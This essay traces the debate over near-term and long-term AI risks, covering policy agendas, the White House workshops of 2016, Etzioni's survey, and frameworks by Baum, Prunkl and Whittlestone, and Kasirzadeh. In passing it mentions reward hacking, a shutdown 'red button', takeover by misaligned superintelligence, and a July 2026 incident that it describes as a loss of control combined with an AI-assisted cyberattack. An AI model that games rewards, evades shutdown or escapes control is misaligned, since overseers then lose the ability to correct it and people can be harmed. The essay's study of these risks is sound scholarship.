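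Some supporters of the principles also had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who had also signed the 2015 letter, told FLI that he agreed with the caution about upper limits, since a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions. But he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from bigger, nearer problems. His examples included job loss, but also a catastrophic harm, a terrorist programming an AI system "to kill all Americans". He found it more plausible that a person would order a massacre than that a machine would decide to commit one.

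### Two agendas for policy

The 2015 document did not cover long-term policy, but by 2017 there was a guide that did. Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He described short-term policy as concerned with "issues society is grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias, increasingly automated surveillance and small-scale job losses. He described long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced, and said they would have very long-lasting consequences.

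Prunkl and Whittlestone later pointed out that the first definition is about when an issue arises and the second is about technological capability. Because of this mismatch, a problem that society will first face in three years, with slightly better AI, meets neither definition. Other issues meet both. Brundage listed algorithmic bias as short-term, but an appendix to the guide suggests that discrimination by AI could be an early example of a much larger problem, in which people gradually hand decisions to systems they do not understand and lose the ability to choose society's direction.

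Brundage called the distinction "not very solid". He noted that advanced AI might arrive sooner than many people expected, and that the worst economic problems might appear later than the safety problems. The second possibility would reverse the order in the 2015 document, which put the economy under the short term. He kept the labels as a "useful preliminary distinction" because most people thought human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term.

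Allan Dafoe, who led Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, organised his agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), by type of question. He compared the task to building a city. Research on the "technical landscape" covers what AI could do and how safe it could be, which is like learning the price and strength of steel before building. Research on "AI politics" covers the rivalries between firms, governments and publics, which are like those between developers and residents. Research on "ideal governance" corresponds to the city's master plan, and covers what institutions people would build if they could cooperate.

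He wrote about "advanced AI", meaning systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, and did not assume it was far off. In his opening scenario, a leading laboratory realises within a year that it could develop superhuman abilities in strategic fields in another 6 to 24 months. He also cited a survey in which the median expert gave AI about a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task within a decade, but warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable.

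Dafoe's agenda counted issues that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had confined to the short term among the extreme risks. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian government robust. AI could give a great power a reason to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it. The agenda listed misaligned superhuman AI as one of four sources of catastrophe. Dafoe thought that races between laboratories or countries would make this catastrophe more likely, so competition over AI could make it harder for anyone to control.

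Dafoe used time labels within technical safety, where he distinguished ultimate goals, such as aligning superintelligence, from intermediate goals and near-term applications, such as self-driving cars that can withstand a mass terrorist hack. He also drew a lesson for advanced AI from Google's photo software, which had labelled images of black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing "gorilla" and similar categories from the service, and Dafoe objected that this kind of patch would not scale or generalise. He wanted long-term thinking to influence current institutions too, because it would be easier to build good principles into them "while the stakes are relatively low".

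### Did the two kinds of work compete?

If short-term and long-term research drew on the same resources, someone would have to choose between them, even if the topics were divided neutrally. The AI safety researcher Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, examined three resources they might share. She saw little competition for money. Donors such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large philanthropic funder, cared specifically about advanced AI and would probably not have funded work that applied only to current systems. FLI's first grants had included some for current economic and legal issues. She described the two budgets as growing and overlapping very little.

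She made a similar argument about people. The field of advanced AI safety was still very small, and people motivated by social justice were likely to work on algorithmic bias anyway, while those motivated by the distant future would work on superintelligence. She made an exception for media attention, because she thought most articles on advanced AI were alarmist and had led some researchers to dismiss a caricature of the risks. She would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

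Krakovna gave no figures, so her case rests on her knowledge of the field. The argument about funding is persuasive, but it assumes that donors' preferences were fixed. The argument about people fits less well with Brundage's guide, which was meant to influence career choices. Her strongest point seems to be that some research serves both purposes. Two such areas were interpretability (the study of how AI systems reach their outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a system). She saw people working on current systems and those working on future ones as "natural allies", and thought the contest over whose issue was better was itself a distraction.

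### A division of labour or a ranking?

| Source | Categories | Dividing criterion | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | Short-term and long-term research | Mainly capability: whether the work concerns AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks | Modest investment in the long term; no ranking |
| Amodei and colleagues | Five accident problems | Where the design process went wrong | No ranking; extreme scenarios set aside |
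| Future of Life Institute, principles | Research; ethics and values; longer-term issues | Subject for the first two, time and capability for the third | Effort in proportion to expected impact |
| Brundage | Short-term and long-term policy | Date for the short term, capability for the long term | Long-term work probably more important and more neglected |
| Krakovna | Immediate and longer-term safety | Current or advanced AI | No ranking; little competition |
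| Dafoe | Technical landscape; politics; ideal governance | Type of question | Extreme risks in focus; no ranking of research within the field |

Most of these authors meant the distinction as a division of labour. Dafoe was the most explicit. He wrote that he had deliberately given no strong advice about which work to prioritise, because there was a vast range of work to do and researchers should follow their own skills and interests. He focused on extreme risks because his readers already cared about them, and added that this did not necessarily make those risks the most important. He was neutral about priorities within AI governance, but wrote that the field itself might address the most important global issue of the century.

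Brundage thought long-term policy probably mattered more than short-term policy, because the stakes were much larger and the ideas less developed. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work addressed it. He granted that people doing short-term work can be surer that the problem is real and that they are helping. A ranking made sense in a career guide, since readers have to choose what to work on. But he also recommended short-term research as a way to build the skills and credibility for "more pressing questions", and advised readers who wanted the greatest impact to treat most jobs in local and state government mainly as experience. Someone who had spent years on algorithmic bias is unlikely to have read this advice as a neutral division of labour.

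## How did a division of research become a charge of distraction?

Andrew Ng sat on the AAAI panel whose 2009 report called for attention to shorter-term challenges. Six years later, when he was building AI systems at the Chinese search company Baidu, a reporter asked him about fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Fusion first ran in February 2015, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

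Ng compared the fear that AI might turn evil, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years, to a fear of overcrowding and pollution on Mars. People might have to deal with those problems in hundreds of years, he said, but working on them now was "just not productive". He worried more about jobs, because machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers.

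Ng's comparison rested on two claims, that the danger was very far away and that he did not know how to work on it productively. As evidence, he used machine translation systems, which had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That was a good reason to think something was missing in 2015, but it was weak evidence of how long researchers would take to find it. When the reporter asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, Ng did not give a date.

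The comparison also depends on people noticing the problem in time. A population on Mars would grow gradually, so settlers could respond as it grew. Those who wanted early work on AI risk feared that a mistake with a superintelligent machine might be irreversible.

By then people were arguing over who could speak for AI researchers. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the technologist Ramez Naam pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. He quoted people who were, beginning with Oren Etzioni. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied by listing prominent researchers who took the danger seriously. That November, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many leading researchers found Nick Bostrom's views implausible, or "a distraction from the near-term benefits and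 moral dilemmas" of AI.

### The White House workshops

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), three would cover law and governance, AI for social good, and safety and control. The fourth was titled "The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term". It was the only one with a time period in its title, and its organisers called it AI Now.

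The event took place in New York on July 7. According to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of it, 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, and a public programme followed in the evening. This near-term agenda, with inequality as one of its four main subjects, differed from earlier ones. The AAAI panel's shorter-term list had consisted largely of things for computer scientists to build, and the 2015 research priorities had no separate entry for discrimination by algorithms.

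Etzioni opened the first workshop, in Seattle, by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later and that people should concentrate on issues like jobs and privacy. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that Etzioni gave a more nuanced answer to an audience question, predicting that increasingly complex software would behave in unexpected ways. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who attended, thought the near term and the long term were connected, because making the decisions of machine learning systems transparent would protect citizens' rights now and make later systems easier to understand.

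The White House also asked for written comments and received 161 responses. The excerpts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* show how hard it was to classify technical problems as near-term or long-term. X, the Google offshoot, endorsed the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the right ones for making "better and safer real-world products". Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute recommended four "shovel ready" research topics for addressing long-term concerns. Two of these, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also among the five X had endorsed.

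### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The government published its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's Committee on Technology agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would achieve general AI "for at least decades". It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It thought the best way to build capacity for the "longer-term speculative risks" was to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The committee said fears of superintelligence deserved some attention but "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

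The committee's own evidence made its forecast look less secure. One footnote gave expert estimates for the arrival of general AI that ranged from 2030, only 14 years off, to centuries away. Another cited a review finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The committee had reason to be wary of optimists. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But a poor forecasting record also weakens confidence in predictions that something will not happen for decades.

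The committee did not compare the two sets of policies, so readers had to take their similarity largely on trust. The AAAI's submission partly supports the claim that they were similar. It said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also called research on making AI safer urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. A government that took the fears more seriously might still have spent far more on controlling advanced systems. The argument also depends partly on the forecast, since a government that expects decades of warning can wait to change its policies.

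The committee recommended that officials monitor AI for milestones that would provide that warning. Researchers at the workshops had suggested some, such as a household robot that could do all routine cleaning as well as a person. Another was a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could apply what it had learned to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian. A single language model can now do all these language tasks.

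In remarks to Wired that MIRI reproduced, President Obama also said that if general AI was three or five decades away, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". That would be true only if the signs were clear and came early enough to act on.

The claim that present work would build capacity for later risks had a technical basis. The committee saw fairness and safety as related because in both, engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that they have succeeded. In an example it borrowed from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a company trains a model to detect false names, and the model learns that a first name found only once in the data is more likely to be false. That works for most people, since invented names tend to be fanciful. But people from a small ethnic group with distinctive names are more likely to have a name that appears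 only once, so the model will wrongly reject more of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the data represent the population accurately.

But some of the methods might not carry over to general AI. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one workshop that the most effective precaution was extensive testing, which meant listing many possible bad outcomes and designing tests for each. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in 2011 that nobody could make such a list for a general AI. Skill in testing a name detector might therefore be of limited use for the systems that worried them most.

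People on opposite sides welcomed the report. MIRI called the result "very promising" and highlighted the recommendation to invest in longer-term research. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, praised the council because it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity". That is an overstatement, since the committee discussed those concerns and recommended research on them. But both sides could find something to like in the report, which did not specify how much money should go to either kind of work.

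### Crawford's charge

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft who co-chaired the AI Now symposium, was less conciliatory. Less than two weeks before the event, Crawford (2016) complained in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article, that warnings about machines smarter than people had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She wrote that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from problems that might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. Her examples included ProPublica's investigation of sentencing software, published the month before.

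In closing lines that Boing Boing reproduced, she suggested that people were worrying about the wrong thing because the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat might be "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She wrote that for people who already faced marginalisation or bias, "the threats are here".

The AAAI panel had also wanted to turn attention away from extreme outcomes, partly to protect the field's reputation. Crawford wanted attention for the people AI was harming. Her observation about who was speaking could help explain why a group of researchers would think of self-modifying machines before biased courts. It does not show that superintelligence is harmless, and human extinction would kill the marginalised as well as the affluent.

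In October, the week of the White House report, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo developed the argument in Nature (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They had helped to organise the workshops, which they thought had revealed a blind spot. Hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, but researchers had no agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects on the people subjected to them. They argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from "the real risks of deployed systems".

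Crawford and Calo described three existing ways of responding to ethical concerns as useful but insufficient, even together. Companies could follow industry practices and legal rules, but they tended to react only after something had gone wrong. Designers could consult likely users about their values and build those values into a product, but this usually assumed that the product would be built. The third approach, thought experiments, had come to dominate public debate. Crawford and Calo put superintelligence in this category, along with the trolley problem, in which a person must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one man instead of five.

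Commentators had applied the trolley problem to self-driving cars, which were already a standard near-term topic. Crawford and Calo objected that the problem gave little guidance on whether to invest in such cars or in public transport, how safe the cars should be before being allowed on the road, or how they would affect congestion and jobs. They criticized the scenario as narrow and hypothetical, not as distant. They also mentioned a "red button" for stopping AI systems that seemed to be getting out of control, as an example of companies taking basic precautions. The Future of Humanity Institute had submitted the research behind such a button to the White House as work on long-term concerns.

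Crawford and Calo proposed social-systems analysis as an alternative. Researchers would consider an AI system's possible effects on everyone concerned, at every stage from conception to regulation, and would draw on law, sociology, anthropology and philosophy as well as computer science. Crawford and Calo applied this approach to software that Chicago police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the software made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. Researchers would examine the history of the police data and compare it with what residents said about policing in their neighbourhoods. They would also check whether the police used similar techniques to identify officers likely to commit misconduct.

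Another case concerned software that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It generally worked well, but it advised doctors to send home patients whose asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the software learned from those records that they were at low risk. Finding the cause of the error required knowing how the hospital treated its patients as well as how the software learned.

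These examples make a strong case for studying AI where people use it, but they don't establish that so few researchers did so because they feared superintelligence. Crawford and Calo didn't measure attention or funding, and they observed that even researchers who rejected the idea of a singularity supported putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. Something other than fear of the distant future must have kept those researchers from examining those systems' effects.

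### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni used data to try to settle whether experts were worried. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a group of distinguished AI researchers. The survey included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the 80 answers as follows.

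| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September, Etzioni added the last two groups together in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* and concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5% of respondents. He contrasted this with the surveys in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the combined estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Etzioni objected that one of the groups surveyed was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and he considered the AAAI Fellows a better sample of leading researchers.

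Combining the two groups hid a large disagreement. Twenty Fellows thought superintelligence would never come, while 54 thought it would. One respondent expected it to take centuries, "but not never."

Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", yet he was among the best-known advocates of research on the risk. They also pointed out that Bostrom himself thought the experts in his surveys had given too little weight to late dates. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon.

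The survey also asked for a single date, which hides uncertainty. A Fellow who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, and expected it later otherwise, would naturally have ticked "more than 25 years", even though a 20% chance of something potentially catastrophic in that time would be alarming. Bostrom's surveys had instead asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell considered the two sets of results entirely consistent, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had also put the 50% point more than 25 years away.

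Even knowing that superintelligence was decades away would not by itself justify waiting. If it were 40 years away and making it safe took 30, researchers would have to begin within ten. Two advocates of such research had already made this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but thought that ensuring a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination. Dafoe and Russell compared the problem to climate change, which people do not ignore merely because its worst effects may be more than 25 years away.

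For evidence about danger, they used Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered thought there was at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That is more relevant than a date, but "on balance bad" could include outcomes far short of extinction, so the figure does not show how many feared an existential catastrophe.

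Etzioni's position was closer to Dafoe and Russell's than the two headlines suggest. His original article had listed the potential risk of superintelligence among "many valid concerns about AI", alongside jobs and autonomous weapons. In his response to them, he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said the White House report had somewhat eased his concern about this. He later proposed signs that AGI was coming, which, according to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that formulate their own learning problems.

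### Too distant, too uncertain or harmful to discuss

The sceptics of 2015 and 2016 often made several objections at once, though each needs a different answer. The most common seems to have been that advanced AI was far off. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (Muehlhauser 2015) collected 19 replies to critics and labelled them by issue. Seven carried the label "timelines", more than any other. Muehlhauser sided with the replies, so the critics may not have described their own views as his labels do. To succeed, the objection has to show that the work can safely wait, which requires both a late date and Ng's further claim that early work would accomplish nothing.

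People can object that a risk is uncertain without saying when it might arrive. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that nobody knew whether a runaway malevolent AI was even possible. It argued that without a "quantifiable risk", officials should not use alarming terms that made an "entirely speculative" risk seem known. This is a sensible rule for public statements but a poor one for deciding what to study, since research is often how people find out whether a risk is real. In 2009 the AAAI panel had recommended studying AI-driven malware before there was any evidence of it. Ng's talk of AI turning evil raises a separate problem, because Dafoe and Russell's worry did not require malice. They feared a machine that was more intelligent than its designers and pursued objectives they had specified badly.

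The objection that attention itself does harm is different again, because someone who accepted that superintelligence was possible and dangerous could still make it. People who made it disagreed about who or what was harmed. Crawford was concerned about people subjected to biased systems. A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery was concerned about AI research, and told the White House that exaggerated beliefs about AI could lead to disappointment, a backlash and fewer innovations.

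In a January 2017 interview with The Ringer, *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain*, Ng called jobs the real issue. Bailey, in *AI disruption and jobs*, quotes Ng accusing fellow AI researchers of being tempted to "whitewash" the problem by pretending that the issue was killer robots. Ng called this "a PR distraction from the real issue, which is job displacement". He had said two years earlier that working on evil AI was unproductive, and he now added that talking about it helped the industry avoid a harder conversation about jobs.

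Dafoe and Russell did not answer this objection in their reply to Etzioni. They showed that a serious risk could be decades away, but Crawford could have granted that and still thought the discussion was taking researchers and money from people AI was already harming. Whether it was doing so depends on what people study, fund and read about, and neither Etzioni nor Bostrom had asked about that in their surveys.

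## What is wrong with sorting AI risks into two periods?

In 2016 most people on both sides of the argument assumed that near-term and long-term issues competed for attention. That October, Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody had to choose between them. His clearest example was a technical problem that researchers had not yet solved, which was how to prevent a machine from doing other harm while it pursues its goal. An army may want a drone that kills terrorists without also killing civilians, and in the distant future people may want a superintelligence that works on the stock market without physically attacking anyone. Progress on this problem would make both machines safer.

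He made a similar point about policy. Computer scientists had less of a tradition of advising governments than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers, and AI companies paid so well that few experts wanted government jobs. Officials who understood AI better would be better able to deal with either kind of threat.

### Presentists, futurists and societalists

Baum developed this into a fuller proposal in 2018, after asking what had drawn people to each side. His "futurists" had two different motives. Some wanted to build a general intelligence because it was a long-standing goal of their field, and accepted that their work might have little practical use for a long time. Others began with an ethical concern for future generations and came to AI only because they thought it might change the course of civilisation. When deciding what deserved their attention, this second group weighed advanced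 AI against nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all against biased software.

Baum's "presentists" were just as mixed. Many AI researchers worked on current systems because they could test them, and considered the effects on society someone else's responsibility. Others cared mainly about those effects. His examples include Andrew Ng and Kate Crawford, who both thought superintelligence was the wrong subject but agreed about little else.

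Baum therefore proposed distinguishing instead between "intellectualists", who think people should develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who think they should develop it for its effects on society. He illustrated this by rewriting the passage in which Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction. In Baum's version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism" about AI, and the problems that deserve attention instead include both bias and a possible existential threat.

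He mainly hoped to make concern for society a normal part of an AI researcher's job, and he expected such norms to last. What counts as long-term AI today may one day be near-term, and researchers who already cared about the effects of their work would then apply that concern to the new systems. Asking which effects mattered might also lead some of them to think about future generations. In the meantime, he suggested emphasising near-term issues, because AI researchers and officials found them easier to take seriously.

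This is a sensible but somewhat one-sided way to build a coalition. Baum thought both sides would benefit from each other's advocacy, but most of the mechanisms he described start with near-term work and lead to concern about long-term risk. Someone working on sentencing software might object to being seen as a potential recruit to the long-term cause.

The realignment also does not settle the argument about priorities. Baum expected societalists to keep disagreeing about which effects to focus on, and called this normal ethical and political debate. He also mentioned a legal scholar's suggestion that lawmakers write rules general enough to survive changes in technology, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Such a rule would last, but only because it leaves open what counts as a benefit, which is what presentists and futurists disagreed about.

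### Connected issues, separate budgets

The summary of Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2019 article *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* calls the divide "a mistake". They objected to seeing the two sets of issues as entirely disconnected. They argued that people who focus on the long term should pay attention to current issues, because the policies, research directions and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect what happens later. People who focus on the short term could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

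The claim that the issues are connected is convincing. A government that learns to audit sentencing software, for instance, will probably be better at auditing later systems. But connected issues can still compete. Road safety and climate policy both concern cars, and a transport ministry still has to divide its budget between them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also kept the categories, writing of "short-termists" and "long-termists" who should learn from each other. A year later, two researchers at Oxford and Cambridge asked whether the categories made sense.

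### Four meanings in two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that writers used the words for at least four different dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* refers to how advanced the AI is. *Impacts* refers to how far into the future its effects on society extend. *Certainty* refers to how well people understand an issue, and *extremity* refers to how large its effects could be.

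They then sorted the published definitions by dimension, drawing on authors already discussed here and on a 2019 paper by Edward Parson and colleagues about AI's strategic context. The results are paraphrased below.

| Dimension | Definitions of "near-term" | Definitions of "long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Baum: existing and near-term AI | Baum: radically transformative AI; Brundage: issues that arise only, or much more, with far more advanced AI |
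| Impacts | Brundage: issues society faces today; Krakovna: problems we face today with AI; Parson and colleagues: current or imminent applications that affect existing legal, political or social concerns | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh: longer-term concerns and opportunities |
| Certainty | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh: challenges with fairly clear players and parameters | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh: concerns that are less certain |
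| Extremity | None | Parson and colleagues: existential risks of extreme advances |

Like Brundage, Parson and colleagues used a different dimension to define each period. They defined the near term by current applications and the long term by the severity of the outcome. A problem that is both current and severe would fit both categories.

None of these authors defined near-term issues as small ones. But if existential risks are classed as "long-term", readers will easily conclude that near-term issues must be minor.

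Prunkl and Whittlestone put capabilities and impacts on a chart, with more advanced AI towards the right and effects further in the future towards the top. They placed the AI Now Institute, which studies the immediate effects of current systems, at the bottom left. Allan Dafoe's centre at Oxford was mostly along the top because it worked on the lasting effects of both current and advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone left certainty and extremity off the chart because they thought these were motives for choosing a problem and did not directly concern time.

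Prunkl and Whittlestone's own work was mostly in the upper left, on the lasting effects of AI that already existed or soon would. They asked, for example, whether existing algorithms could make social inequality irreversible. They thought researchers had neglected this area, and the old labels may help explain why. People associate "near-term" with current systems and immediate harm, and "long-term" with superintelligence, so neither label makes them think of a current system whose effects build up over decades.

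One weakness of the scheme is that "impacts" still combines when an effect begins with how long it lasts. An unfair prison sentence begins immediately and may affect a family for generations, while a disaster in 2090 might last only a week. Earlier in the paper, Prunkl and Whittlestone list when issues arise and how long their consequences last as separate meanings, and it is not clear why they later merged them.

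"Long-lasting" is also ambiguous. It might mean fifty years to a sociologist, and it means millions of years to some futurists. Baum thought present cases of racial bias might have limited effects in the long run, at least compared with transformative AI. A futurist who thinks in millions of years could find nothing in the upper left of the chart long-term enough to matter.

### Five issues on four dimensions

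The dimensions are easier to judge with cases. The placements below are rough, and people could reasonably argue about most of them.

| Issue | Usual label | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentencing score | Near-term | Existing software | Immediate, but may entrench inequality | Error rates measured; lasting effects unclear | Severe for the people sentenced |
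| Loss of privacy norms | Near-term | Existing systems | Gradual, over decades | Data collection well documented; where it leads is not | Nearly everyone, often mildly at first |
| Autonomous weapons | Near-term | Existing and somewhat better systems | From a single strike to a lasting shift in power | Mixed | From a few deaths to a major war |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Near-term | Existing systems | Usually immediate | Some attacks documented; the worst cases hypothetical | From stolen data to failing power grids |
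| Loss of control | Long-term | Mostly more advanced systems | Possibly sudden, possibly permanent | Early and disputed evidence | Up to human extinction |

The sentencing score fits its label best. The label fails only to convey that the effects may last.

Changes in privacy norms fit poorly into the split between near-term and long-term risks. Existing systems are changing what people expect to keep to themselves, but there may never be a particular day on which anyone is harmed. Researchers who think of the issue as near-term are likely to look for immediate victims, such as people whose medical records leaked, and could easily miss a generation that has stopped expecting privacy.

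Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that writers usually give autonomous weapons as a near-term example, while Dafoe counted them among the extreme risks in his 2018 agenda. These classifications are compatible because the usual label reflects how advanced the weapons are, and Dafoe was concerned with how much damage they could do. But a reader who had only the labels would think they disagreed, or would assume that a near-term technology could not have such large consequences.

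Cyberattacks are hard to sort for a different reason. When the AAAI panel put AI-driven malware on its shorter-term list in 2009, the capabilities it required were near, but the risk was still uncertain. Evidence has since accumulated, but the label has changed little. The possible damage also ranges widely, and an attacker could kill many people by shutting down hospitals or power grids without anything resembling superintelligence.

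When Prunkl and Whittlestone published their paper in 2020, loss of control was the standard example of a long-term issue. It seemed distant, speculative and extreme. It has fit that category less neatly since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which was both a loss of control and an AI-assisted cyberattack. The incident therefore belongs in two rows of the table, one usually called near-term and the other long-term.

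The two-way split misclassifies privacy norms, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control is now hard to place in it too. The four dimensions work better, but applying them takes more care than a simple table allows. For example, "autonomous weapons" covers everything from a drone that picks its own target to an army that no longer needs its soldiers' consent, so the issue would have to be split into separate scenarios before it could be classified properly.

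The gap between the two periods causes practical problems. An essay on a University of Cambridge page argues that near-term work tends to be reactive. Algorithmic bias and data privacy became widely recognised problems after well-publicised mistakes, including a data privacy breach in a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and a London hospital. Such damage becomes harder to repair as AI spreads into more important parts of society. Long-term work, by contrast, is so abstract that people struggle to draw advice from it about what to do today. The essay compares these problems to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't easily predict the effects of a young technology, and by the time they can see them it is often too late to change them. Some researchers responded by proposing a category between the two.

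### What people were really disagreeing about

Prunkl and Whittlestone also asked why researchers had different priorities. They thought the main tension might be between working on potentially extreme problems and working on well-understood ones. These goals conflict because evidence about unprecedented events is scarce. Researchers who care most about the size of the possible harm will tend to focus on advanced AI, while those who want firm evidence will tend to focus on systems already in use.

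Prunkl and Whittlestone found that disagreements about values underlie this. People differ over whether they owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later, and over whether to put the worst-off members of society first. They expected people who put the worst off first to work on social justice, whatever their views on certainty and extremity. That seems likely, but if future people count equally, and an AI-enabled tyranny could make billions of them miserable, concern for the worst off might lead to work on advanced AI instead.

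Other disagreements are about facts. People disagree about how fast AI will improve over the next few years, and so about whether preparing for powerful systems is urgent or can wait until today's problems are fixed. They also disagree about how severe particular harms will be, such as the loss of privacy, and about whether anything they do now would help. Ng's remark about Mars mostly expressed doubt that acting now would help.

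It helps to separate the reasons for putting off work on long-term AI risk because each depends on a different question. A better forecast could change the mind of someone who is waiting because advanced AI seems far away. It would do little to persuade someone who doubts that early research can help, and nothing to persuade someone who thinks we have stronger duties to the living. Oren Etzioni's exchange with Dafoe and Stuart Russell went wrong partly because Etzioni used a survey about when advanced AI would arrive to answer an argument that did not depend on the date.

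Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers say what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", explain the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand why others chose differently. They praised Dafoe for stating openly that his agenda focused on extreme risks, but wanted him to give more of his reasons. This modest advice would have prevented some misunderstandings, but two researchers who followed it might still disagree about future generations.

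### Collapse without a decisive moment

A scheme of four dimensions treats each issue separately, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the greatest danger could come from several issues together.

She began with the usual contrast between existential risks and what she calls social risks, such as discrimination, disinformation and surveillance. People generally separate the two by how far the harm extends and whether society can recover from it. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk, said that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and were not "existentially serious". The philosopher Toby Ord had written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

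In what Kasirzadeh called the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event on a very large scale, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compared this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions can add up to a major effect.

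To explain how small harms could grow, she borrowed from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance, such as a trading error in a financial market, starts in one place and spreads through connections, as automated traders respond to the error and then to each other. Their responses make the disturbance larger, and past a threshold the whole system may change abruptly. In the decisive case, a single AI causes the disruption and can reach everything. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems damage different parts of society, and each kind of damage makes the others harder to repair.

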